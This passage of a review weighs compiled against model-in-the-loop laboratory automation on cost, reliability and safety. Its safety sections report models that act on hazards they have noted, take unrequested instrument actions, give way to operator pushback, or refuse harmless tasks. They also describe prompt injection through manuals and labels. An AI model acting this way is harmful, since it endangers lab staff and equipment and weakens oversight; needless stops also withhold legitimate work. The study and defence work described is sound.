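Compiling costs something once and then saves money on every run. Let C be the cost of producing and checking the compiled protocol, a the cost of an interpreted run and r the cost of a compiled run. Compiling pays for itself after this many runs:

```
break-even = C / (a - r)
```

García-Carrasco and colleagues applied this formula to three kinds of app task. Recording successful agent runs and compiling them cost between 6 and 13 cents per task, while each agent run cost less than half a cent and each compiled run cost almost nothing. Compiling broke even after 31, 41 and 50 runs for the three kinds of task. Trooskens and colleagues counted tokens instead. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens and a direct model call took 552, so compiling used fewer tokens overall after about 17 uses.

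In a laboratory, people's time may matter more than model fees. Suppose a scientist spends two hours checking a compiled protocol, at $50 an hour, while each interpreted run costs $2.50 in model fees (all figures are illustrative). The break-even point is 40 runs. If someone also has to watch each interpreted run for 15 minutes, each one costs $15 and the break-even point falls to seven runs. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on how much supervision each approach needs.

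Programming a robot's movements can also make C large. In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent adapt a robotic arm to remove a bottle cap in two laboratories. The agent used 23 million tokens in one laboratory and 41 million in the other. The saved programs could then repeat the task in the same setting.

*Agentic Compilation* (2026), a paper on web automation, treats the model cost of a compiled program as fixed, however often it runs. That is true only while the program remains valid. If a laboratory changes its protocol every ten runs and each change needs a full new check, it will never reach a break-even point of 40 runs.

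Compiling can cost more than working step by step when a task runs only once. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that writes and tests a complete program for every web task before touching the live site. It cost about twice as much as a step-by-step agent with the same access and took 3.8 times as long. The extra checking was meant to make the agent safer.

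### How errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps fail independently, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ. Xu and colleagues use this formula to explain why they check every step. If each operation succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a run of 20 operations succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and an illustrative run of 100 succeeds 37 per cent of the time. If the system catches and repairs 90 per cent of the errors, the failure rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and 90 per cent of the 100-operation runs succeed.

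The same arithmetic applies to a compiled run, because pumps and grippers fail whoever wrote the commands. Let h be the chance of a hardware fault at each step. A compiled run with no handlers for these faults fails at rate h per step. A model in the loop might repair a fraction c of the faults but also introduce new errors at a rate m, counting only those that nobody corrects. Its failure rate is approximately:

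```
m + (1 - c) × h
```

The model therefore improves reliability only if it introduces fewer uncorrected errors (m) than the number of hardware faults it repairs (c × h). For illustration, if there is one hardware fault per 1,000 steps and the model repairs 90 per cent of them, it must introduce fewer than 0.9 uncorrected errors per 1,000 steps. A model has more chances to help on an unreliable platform than on well-maintained equipment, where faults are few and it can easily do more harm than good.

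If a translation error makes a compiled protocol specify a tenfold dilution instead of the hundredfold one in the written protocol, every run will contain the same mistake. The results may agree closely with one another, so repeating the experiment won't reveal the mistake, but comparing the result with a known standard or an independent method could. Once somebody finds it, correcting one line fixes all later runs. When a model interprets the protocol during each run, it could make the mistake in one run but not the next. The inconsistent results make the problem easier to notice, but its cause is harder to remove.

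It helps to catch mistakes before the first run. In Trooskens and colleagues' tests, 16 of 400 programs (4 per cent) were valid code that gave wrong answers. A comparison with known correct answers caught all 16 before use. A laboratory can run the same check with a standard sample, but not with an experiment whose result nobody knows. Li and colleagues' LabCompiler keeps the output of each stage, which makes it easier to tell whether the software misread the text or wrote the wrong device command.

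Errors are often not independent, although the formula assumes that they are. Suppose a model misreads the plate layout in one run out of 100 and puts every sample in that run in the wrong well. The average error rate is 1 per cent per step, but 99 per cent of runs succeed, instead of the 37 per cent that the formula predicts for 100 steps. Errors can also cause other errors. A contaminated pipette tip affects every later well it touches, and a false entry in the history can lead to model errors for the rest of the run.

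Several checks can also miss the same error. Setty and colleagues' camera, for example, missed most failed transfers of water. A 90 per cent detection rate averaged over many liquids would be misleading for a protocol that uses only water, and repeating the check with the same model would add little. A different kind of sensor, such as a balance, would be more useful.

### Repeating a run

Alampara and colleagues rated the reproducibility of interpreted automation as only medium. Its results vary partly because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but small numerical differences on the provider's servers can still change the output. Trooskens and colleagues found that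 direct model calls at temperature zero were 95 per cent reproducible, compared with 100 per cent for compiled code.

Even small variations in decisions matter over a long run. As an illustration, if each of 200 decisions had an independent 95 per cent chance of being the same in two runs, the runs would match throughout less than once in 25,000 attempts. Their results could still agree, just as a chemist can reach the same endpoint with different additions. The scientifically important comparison is between the final measurements, and it requires several complete runs.

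Model updates are a longer-term problem. A laboratory can avoid them by keeping a copy of an open model on its own computers, but then it can't use the strongest closed models. A compiled protocol doesn't depend on the model after translation.

Repeating a compiled experiment exactly depends on somebody keeping the translated file. García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled the same recordings three times for each task. For one task, the three workflows had 20, 15 and 19 steps. All nine workflows solved all ten of their test cases, so the differences did no harm there. In a laboratory, two such translations might mix or rinse at different points, so a scientist should rerun the saved protocol instead of asking a model for a new one.

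An interpreted run needs a much fuller record:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings, including reasoning effort | Another version may make different choices |
| Full prompt, tool descriptions and version of the harness | Small changes in wording or limits can change a tool call |
| Saved notes and programs at the start | They affect what the model tries |
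| Every reading and image, with its time | The model bases its decisions on them |
| Each tool call and the command that reached the instrument | The harness may reject or translate a request |
| Every action by an operator | A refill or a moved plate changes the lab state |
| Reagent batches, calibrations and starting positions | The same commands can have different effects |

Xu and colleagues followed several of these rules. Each run used the same model and reasoning effort in a new session, with no access to records of other runs. The software copied the skill store before and after each run. In their review *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (2025, since updated to September 2026), Kumar, Kumar and Lagun also warn against using a single scale to rank results from different prompts, model versions and settings.

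With a full record, a scientist can repeat the run in two ways. They can send the recorded commands to the instruments at the recorded times, without the model. This turns the old run into a compiled protocol and tests whether the same actions give the same result. The protocol would fail for a titration of a more concentrated sample, because the recorded additions would stop before the endpoint. Alternatively, the scientist can give the model the same starting information and let it choose again, which tests whether the method works despite different choices. A paper that reports a repeated run should specify which kind of repeat the researchers did.

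### Comparisons on laboratory equipment

No controlled comparison of the two approaches in a chemistry or biology laboratory appears to exist. In such a study, one model would use the same instruments, functions and protocols throughout, writing a complete program in some runs and choosing one step at a time in others. The study would also need repeated runs, some with planted faults, because reacting to faults is the main advantage of interpreted automation.

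The nearest equivalent is a study in optics, *Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on 410 tasks with real equipment for fibre-optic networks. In one set-up, the models made tool calls to 64 prepared functions for eight devices. In the other, they wrote control code from the devices' manuals or example code. Commercial models succeeded in 98.8 per cent of tasks with tool calls, at $0.004 to $0.15 per task. Code generation succeeded in at most 50 or 55 per cent (the paper gives both figures).

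Working step by step did better in this comparison, but the two set-ups differed in more than timing. With tool calls, the models could use functions that people had already written and tested, whereas with code generation they also had to work out the device commands. The tasks were also short, with one to three actions in the basic cases, so errors and costs had little time to build up. The result is good evidence for giving a model well-tested functions, which a compiled protocol can also call.

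### Comparisons in robotics and general software

Si and colleagues came closer to a fair test, although their robots were simulated. They tried 700 tasks, such as picking up and placing objects, using two set-ups that gave GPT-6 Astra the same basic robot functions. In one, the model made separate tool calls and received images after every movement. In the other, it wrote short programs that combined several functions, checked the results, retried if necessary and returned only the images the model requested.

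| Measure | Tool calls | Short programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 63.1% | 71.7% |
| Model calls per task | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Input tokens per task | 788,000 | 276,000 |
| Model cost per task | $1.63 | $0.74 |

The last three rows cover only tasks that both set-ups solved. Tokens fell by 65 per cent but cost fell by only 55 per cent, partly because caching had already made the repeated history cheaper. A limit on the number of model calls may have helped the programs, since they needed fewer calls. The model received the results of one program before writing the next, so the comparison is evidence for taking larger steps within a run, not for compiling a whole experiment in advance.

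*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) reports a similar advantage for robot agents that use programs written beforehand. With these programs, all four agents succeeded more often than when they worked step by step, and three used less time and fewer tokens during the task. But the study did not measure the cost of writing the programs, which is C in the break-even formula.

García-Carrasco and colleagues report the best figures for complete programs that run without the agent. Their compiled workflows solved all 30 test cases, while the original agent solved 29. The typical run was 98 times cheaper and 76 times faster. Two of the three workflows still used a model for one or two narrow choices, such as matching a request to a music genre.

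From a single recorded successful run, the compiler produced workflows that solved only four of ten alarm tasks and two of ten song tasks, because it treated details of that run as fixed parts of the procedure. With three examples, its workflows solved all of them. A laboratory that compiles a protocol from one successful interpreted run could make the same mistake, for example by fixing a stirring time that should depend on the sample.

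The gains in office software are smaller. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) finds that a model used fewer tokens when it called its tools from a program than when it made separate tool calls, and that it performed similarly or slightly better.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared single scripts with separate tool calls across 14 models and 309 tasks. Scripts were at least as accurate for 11 of the models. With scripts, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 72.2 to 82.8 per cent. GPT-4o's fell from 81.9 to 55.0 per cent because it formatted line breaks incorrectly, so older comparisons may underestimate scripts. In a separate test with chains of 2 to 20 calls, scripts had an 18.8 percentage point advantage once a chain reached 12 calls, but none on short chains. Scripts were also faster for 13 of the 14 models. For groups of independent calls, they used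 fewer tokens only above about 26 calls, because their instructions were longer.

These tests are limited as a guide to laboratory work because the functions only returned the inputs they received, so the models never had to respond to a real result. If one call depended on another, the model could calculate the missing value itself, such as the circumference of a circle. A chemist can't calculate a reaction's yield in advance, so a script has to measure it during the run and contain a rule for using the result.

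## Physical safety, human review and misuse

A wrong command in a laboratory can injure someone or ruin an instrument, so the choice between compiled and interpreted automation depends on safety as well as speed and cost. A laboratory can stop harmful actions by checking the whole plan before the run, checking each command, using safeguards in the device, or having a person watch or approve the work. Compiled automation provides a complete plan to check, whereas a laboratory using interpreted automation has to rely more on the other safeguards.

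### Where each harm can be stopped

| Harm | In the whole plan | At each command | In the device | By a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spill | Add up the volumes going into each vessel | Compare the volume with the space left in the vessel | Leak sensor in a tray | Sees liquid on the bench |
| Collision | Simulate the movements | Compare the path with current positions | Arm that stops on contact | Presses the emergency stop |
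| Hazardous mixture | Trace which chemicals meet in each vessel | Compare the chemical with the vessel's contents | Very little, because a pump can't identify a liquid | Recognises an incompatible pair |
| Overheating | Check temperatures and heating times | Refuse a setting above the limit | Cut-out switch that works without software | Notices boiling or smoke |
| Action nobody asked for | Look for steps missing from the written protocol | Allow only the operations the task needs | Lock on sensitive functions | Refuses approval |
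| Deliberate misuse | Judge what the whole procedure produces | Check one material or operation at a time | Very little | Asks who wants the experiment and why |

Safety limits built into a device still work when the software is wrong. A heater with a mechanical cut-out switches off at its limit whether a chemist or a language model chose the temperature.

Hazardous mixtures are harder to stop because each command can look ordinary. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a study of language models that control robots, gives the example of pouring a clear liquid into a waste beaker, which is routine unless the liquid is bleach and the beaker holds acid. *Risks of AI scientists* warns that an agent could follow every step of a synthesis correctly and still produce a toxic gas. VERID, described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, checks for hazardous mixtures before a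 command runs. Its digital twin contains a table of incompatible chemicals, along with limits on volumes, clearances and stirring speeds. The table can only block combinations that somebody has listed.

According to *PREVENT* (2025), the laser scanners and force sensors on mobile laboratory robots don't detect small hazards such as vials, contaminated gloves or puddles on the floor. A robot may also drop a vial without detecting it. A fixed program would then continue, as would a language model that received no camera image.

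### What a reviewer can check in a complete plan

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes agent software that runs at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator facility in the United States. The model writes a complete plan before it makes any tool call, listing which steps depend on the results of others. An operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Read-only analyses can run without approval, but a person must approve any operation that changes the accelerator's control system. Hellert and colleagues argue that agents working step by step give people few natural points to intervene before a costly or irreversible action.

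A reviewer who has the whole plan can also judge each step in light of the others. Suppose step 3 leaves acid in a waste bottle and step 9 adds bleach to the same bottle. The reviewer can see the problem because both steps are on the page. Someone who approves one step at a time would have to remember step 3 when step 9 comes up, perhaps two hours later.

A reviewer can't tell from the plan whether the bench matches it. *La Agente Óptima*, the agent-run laboratory that restarts after known faults, therefore requires a second kind of approval. A technician must complete a setup form for the robot's deck before any campaign can start, and the software won't run a robot without vials. The form opens only on the robot's own computer, so the remote agent can't fill it in.

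This is a sensible complement to a compiled protocol, but it depends on the technician looking carefully and describes the bench only as it was at the start. Live checks like those in Experiment-as-Code can detect later changes if a sensor or record shows them.

### How well models recognise hazards

The main safety argument for interpreted automation is that a model in the loop could detect that something on the bench looks wrong and stop. This argument depends on the model recognising hazards.

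Hsu and colleagues, who built PRISM, write that even state-of-the-art models miss critical laboratory hazards over 30 per cent of the time. The figure appears to come from *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a set of questions and scenarios about laboratory safety. No model they tested scored above 70 per cent at identifying hazards. Much stronger models have appeared since, so that result is out of date.

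Sun, Chi and colleagues ran a harder test in *LABSHIELD* (March 2026). They photographed a workbench, a sink and a fume hood through a robot's cameras and wrote 164 tasks for these scenes. GPT-5.2 answered 76.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 92.0 per cent for people. When models had to find the unsafe object themselves, explain the danger and plan a safe response, GPT-5.2's safety score was only 53.7 out of 100, compared with 87.3 for people. No other model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic did better. Multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well models would do at a real bench, because the options suggest what to look for.

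The newest results are Alt's, from November 2026. Alt gave six models 11 tasks, including six in a simulated laboratory. Each instruction was harmless on its own but dangerous in the scene where it was given. One instruction was to put everything that needed cooling into the fridge, but one item was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was for reagents. The only safe response was to decline and tell a person.

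Alt presented the same tasks in several ways, two of which closely match compiled and interpreted automation. In one, the model read a written log of the scene and produced a complete plan of robot commands. In the other, it read the same kind of log but issued one command at a time and received the result. Alt's counts for all six models give these rates:

| What the model did | Cases that included the dangerous action |
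|---|---|
| Gave advice about an imagined robot | 14% |
| Wrote a complete plan from a written log | 32% |
| Gave one command at a time, from a written log | 38% |
| Gave one command at a time, from camera images of a simulated robot | 47% |

The gap between complete plans and single commands is small enough to be due to chance, and it varied widely between tasks. In a household task, models put a knife into a child's toy box in 1 of 60 plans but in 34 of 60 step-by-step runs. When the task was to light a candle below a curtain, 48 plans were dangerous, compared with 14 step-by-step runs. However, a language model graded the plans and may have been too strict about the candle. The test therefore gives no clear reason to prefer either approach for safety.

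The choice of model mattered much more. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took the dangerous action in at most 10 per cent of cases in any setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 11 to 31 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, did so in 2 per cent of cases when giving advice but 80 per cent when controlling the simulated robot, so a laboratory that tested it only with written questions would have thought it safe.

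In 73 per cent of the dangerous cases, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly reasoned that mixing two stock bottles would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its final report, and then mixed them anyway. Alt suggests having separate software check each pour against the laboratory's records, which would work even if the model ignored its own warning.

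The safest models also stopped when they didn't need to. GPT-6.1 Sol left 32 per cent of hazard-free laboratory tasks unfinished and GPT-6 Astra left 41 per cent, often because they asked where to pour a harmless liquid. Each unnecessary question takes someone's time, and people who receive many of them may start to answer without checking. Alt's study was small and used only simulated robots, so the rates could be quite different on a real bench.

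### Actions nobody asked for

A model in the loop can also act outside its instructions before anyone has reviewed the action. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) recorded this on a real instrument in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*. In their system, AILA, a language model read the microscope's documentation, wrote a Python script for each stage of an experiment and ran it. They tested four models on 100 tasks, such as imaging a surface and calculating its roughness, and ran each task three times per model.

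The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are history:

| Model | Attempts that failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.6% |

GPT-4o succeeded in all three attempts on 65 per cent of the tasks. Its success rate was 88.3 per cent on tasks that needed only the documentation, but 23.3 per cent when it also had to analyse an image. Most of its failures were faulty code, which usually wastes time without doing damage.

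GPT-4o failed to follow its instructions in 5.7 per cent of attempts, or about 17 out of 300. In one attempt, Mandal and colleagues told it only to change the cantilever, the small flexible arm that carries the tip, but it also moved the tip, which they considered potentially risky. In another, it was supposed to take an image and calculate friction, but added further actions. They call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and saw it in other models too. The final answer was sometimes still correct, so checking only the final answer would miss the problem.

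Mandal and colleagues responded by giving AILA access to the documentation for the microscope's general operations but not for critical ones, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, where a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. This precaution is useful, but it would not have prevented the unrequested movement, because controlling the tip counts as a general operation. A stricter harness could permit only the operations that the current task needs. In compiled automation, the extra movement would have appeared in the script, and a reviewer could have deleted it before the run.

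### Checking each command

*PUDA* (2026) describes a harness that gives the model less freedom than AILA did. During an experiment, the agent can choose a named command and fill in its settings, but it can't rewrite the code that drives the device, which people have already reviewed. This prevents a badly written script from reaching the motors, although the agent could still choose a permitted command at the wrong moment.

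Before each action, the software in *LabEvolver* (2026) checks whether the request has the right form, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically possible. For example, it blocks the robotic arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. When it blocks an action, it sends the model the reason so that the model can choose another.

Somebody has to write such checks, and most laboratory safety rules exist only in English. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to translate these rules into checks that software can run. One rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. The translated version lists both chemicals, the commands to watch (pour, transfer and mix), the condition to test and the response (blocking the command). During a run, ordinary software compares each of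 these commands with the current contents of the vessels.

In a simulated laboratory, with rules from sources the model had not seen in training, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8 per cent when the trained model translated the rules and 39.5 per cent when an untrained model did. Checks were in place in both cases, so the difference measures how much the training helped. The lower rate is still high, partly because the trained system reproduced the exact condition of a rule only 23.1 per cent of the time. It also interfered wrongly in 6.2 per cent of cases. A safety officer could correct the translated rules once, before any run, and the checks would then apply to both compiled and interpreted automation.

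### Asking a person to approve every step

If a person approved every command, most unrequested actions would never reach the instrument. Mandal and colleagues considered this but decided against it because the experiment would move only as fast as the person responded. Setty and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can check the results in every well of a large automated experiment.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), a researcher approved a whole campaign instead. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, had to find which of 28 small reactions produced the most of an orange dye-like compound. It sent samples to an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. Before the campaign, the agent drafted limits, including the method, the number of injections and the wells it could use. The researcher approved these limits once and separately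 switched on the agent's access to the instrument. The agent could then choose and submit measurements by itself.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the software refused or postponed 12 of them. In one, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had given the agent access. Most of the others were duplicates or conflicts over the instrument. At one point the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

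If a person needed one minute to approve each tool call (an illustrative figure), approving 465 calls would take almost eight hours, while approving only the agent's 31 injections would take about half an hour. Somebody would still have to stay available, because the requests would arrive throughout the campaign.

An approval like this protects the laboratory only if changing the limits requires a new approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the database, bypassing the approval step. This change did no harm, but a dangerous one could have bypassed approval the same way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cover access to the instrument and don't assess whether an experiment is chemically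 hazardous. They did not test the emergency stop during the campaign.

Other designs require approval only for actions that have consequences. In PUDA, an agent can wait for a person's approval before it moves an instrument, applies a voltage, heats a reactor or uses up a sample. At a busy bench, that could still be most of the steps. *La Agente Óptima* calls a person when the same fault occurs twice in a row, even if the software would normally recover from it. This requires much less human attention, but it doesn't prevent a harmful step that runs without a fault.

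People can also approve dangerous actions too casually. When a model in Alt's study declined a dangerous task, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times without mentioning the hazard. In the step-by-step settings, the models gave way in 22 per cent of these cases, usually after the first reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 cases but gave way to pushback in another 54. The two GPT models never gave way. Alt recommends rules for who may override a refusal and what they must acknowledge. For example, a harness could require the operator to name the hazard before the command goes through. An operator who believes the bottle contains water would then find out that the records list it as acid.

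### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text and can confuse them. An attacker can exploit this by planting an instruction in material the model will read, which is called prompt injection. In a laboratory, the instruction might be on a web page, in a manual, in the comments of an instrument file or on a label in front of a camera. Alt cites several 2026 studies of such attacks on robots. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026) tests chemistry and materials agents for the same weakness, including whether an attack changes the materials or protocols they propose.

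Interpreted automation is more exposed because the model may read new text between any two commands. LabApprentice's agent, for example, programmed its potentiostat during a run using the manufacturer's files. If somebody had tampered with those files, the agent might have chosen a wrong setting in its next command or saved a faulty program that would affect later runs. The harness would still enforce its limits, such as refusing a tilt of 95 degrees, whatever the model had read. But a planted instruction could call for something within those limits, such as skipping a rinse.

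Compiled automation limits this risk to the time before the run. PRISM gathers procedures from the web when it plans an experiment, so a tampered page could still introduce a bad step. That step would be in the protocol, where a critic or a person could find it. PRISM's simulation would probably not detect it unless it caused a collision or an impossible movement.

Once a compiled run has started, a sentence hidden in an instrument file has no effect, because the program reads only the values it was written to read. A false number could still make the program take the wrong branch, but that branch would contain only steps that someone had already written and could have reviewed. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* applies the same principle to websites.

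A laboratory that needs a model in the loop can get part of this protection by having ordinary software read the files first. If a balance file is supposed to contain a weight, the software can pass only that number to the model. This is harder with manuals because the model needs the sentences themselves.

### Screening for deliberate misuse

The safeguards described so far assume that the person requesting an experiment means well. Screening for misuse requires considering what the experiment is for.

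Early agents screened individual chemicals. *ChemCrow* (2023) describes a tool that ran automatically whenever a user asked how to make a molecule. The tool checked the molecule against international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stopped the agent if it found a match. In the journal version, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, the agent also stops if it judges a reaction dangerous. These checks require few resources and give a clear answer for any listed chemical. They are little help in assessing ordinary materials and operations, which have many legitimate uses.

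The purpose of a step often becomes clear only from the rest of the procedure. With a compiled protocol, a screener can examine the starting materials, amounts, order of steps and intended product together. In interpreted automation, the later steps don't exist yet, so the harness has to screen the goal at the start and reassess the accumulated steps as the run goes on. If it screens each tool call separately, it will approve many calls without checking what they would produce in combination.

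*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that companies that make DNA to order can miss a risk if they check each order separately, because some risks are visible only across several orders. It recommends authorising users and monitoring their orders together. A laboratory would likewise need records that cover several experiments, because even a complete protocol describes only one.

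The question of why a customer wants a result is most pressing for cloud laboratories, whose staff may never meet the customer. Technical checks on a design don't show what it is for. Ginkgo's schema, for example, tested whether GPT-5's plate designs were workable but had no rules about their purpose.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) points out that a customer can design an experiment in one country and have robots carry it out in another, and that current biosecurity policy doesn't deal with the combination of capable models and remote laboratories. It discusses a proposal for cloud laboratories to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to form a security consortium like the one gene synthesis companies set up.

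People still do some of this screening informally. When GPT-5 suggested new reagents for its protein experiments, Ginkgo's staff had to find and buy them, which gave them a chance to question an unusual request. A cloud laboratory that also automates its purchasing would lose that chance unless it added another check.
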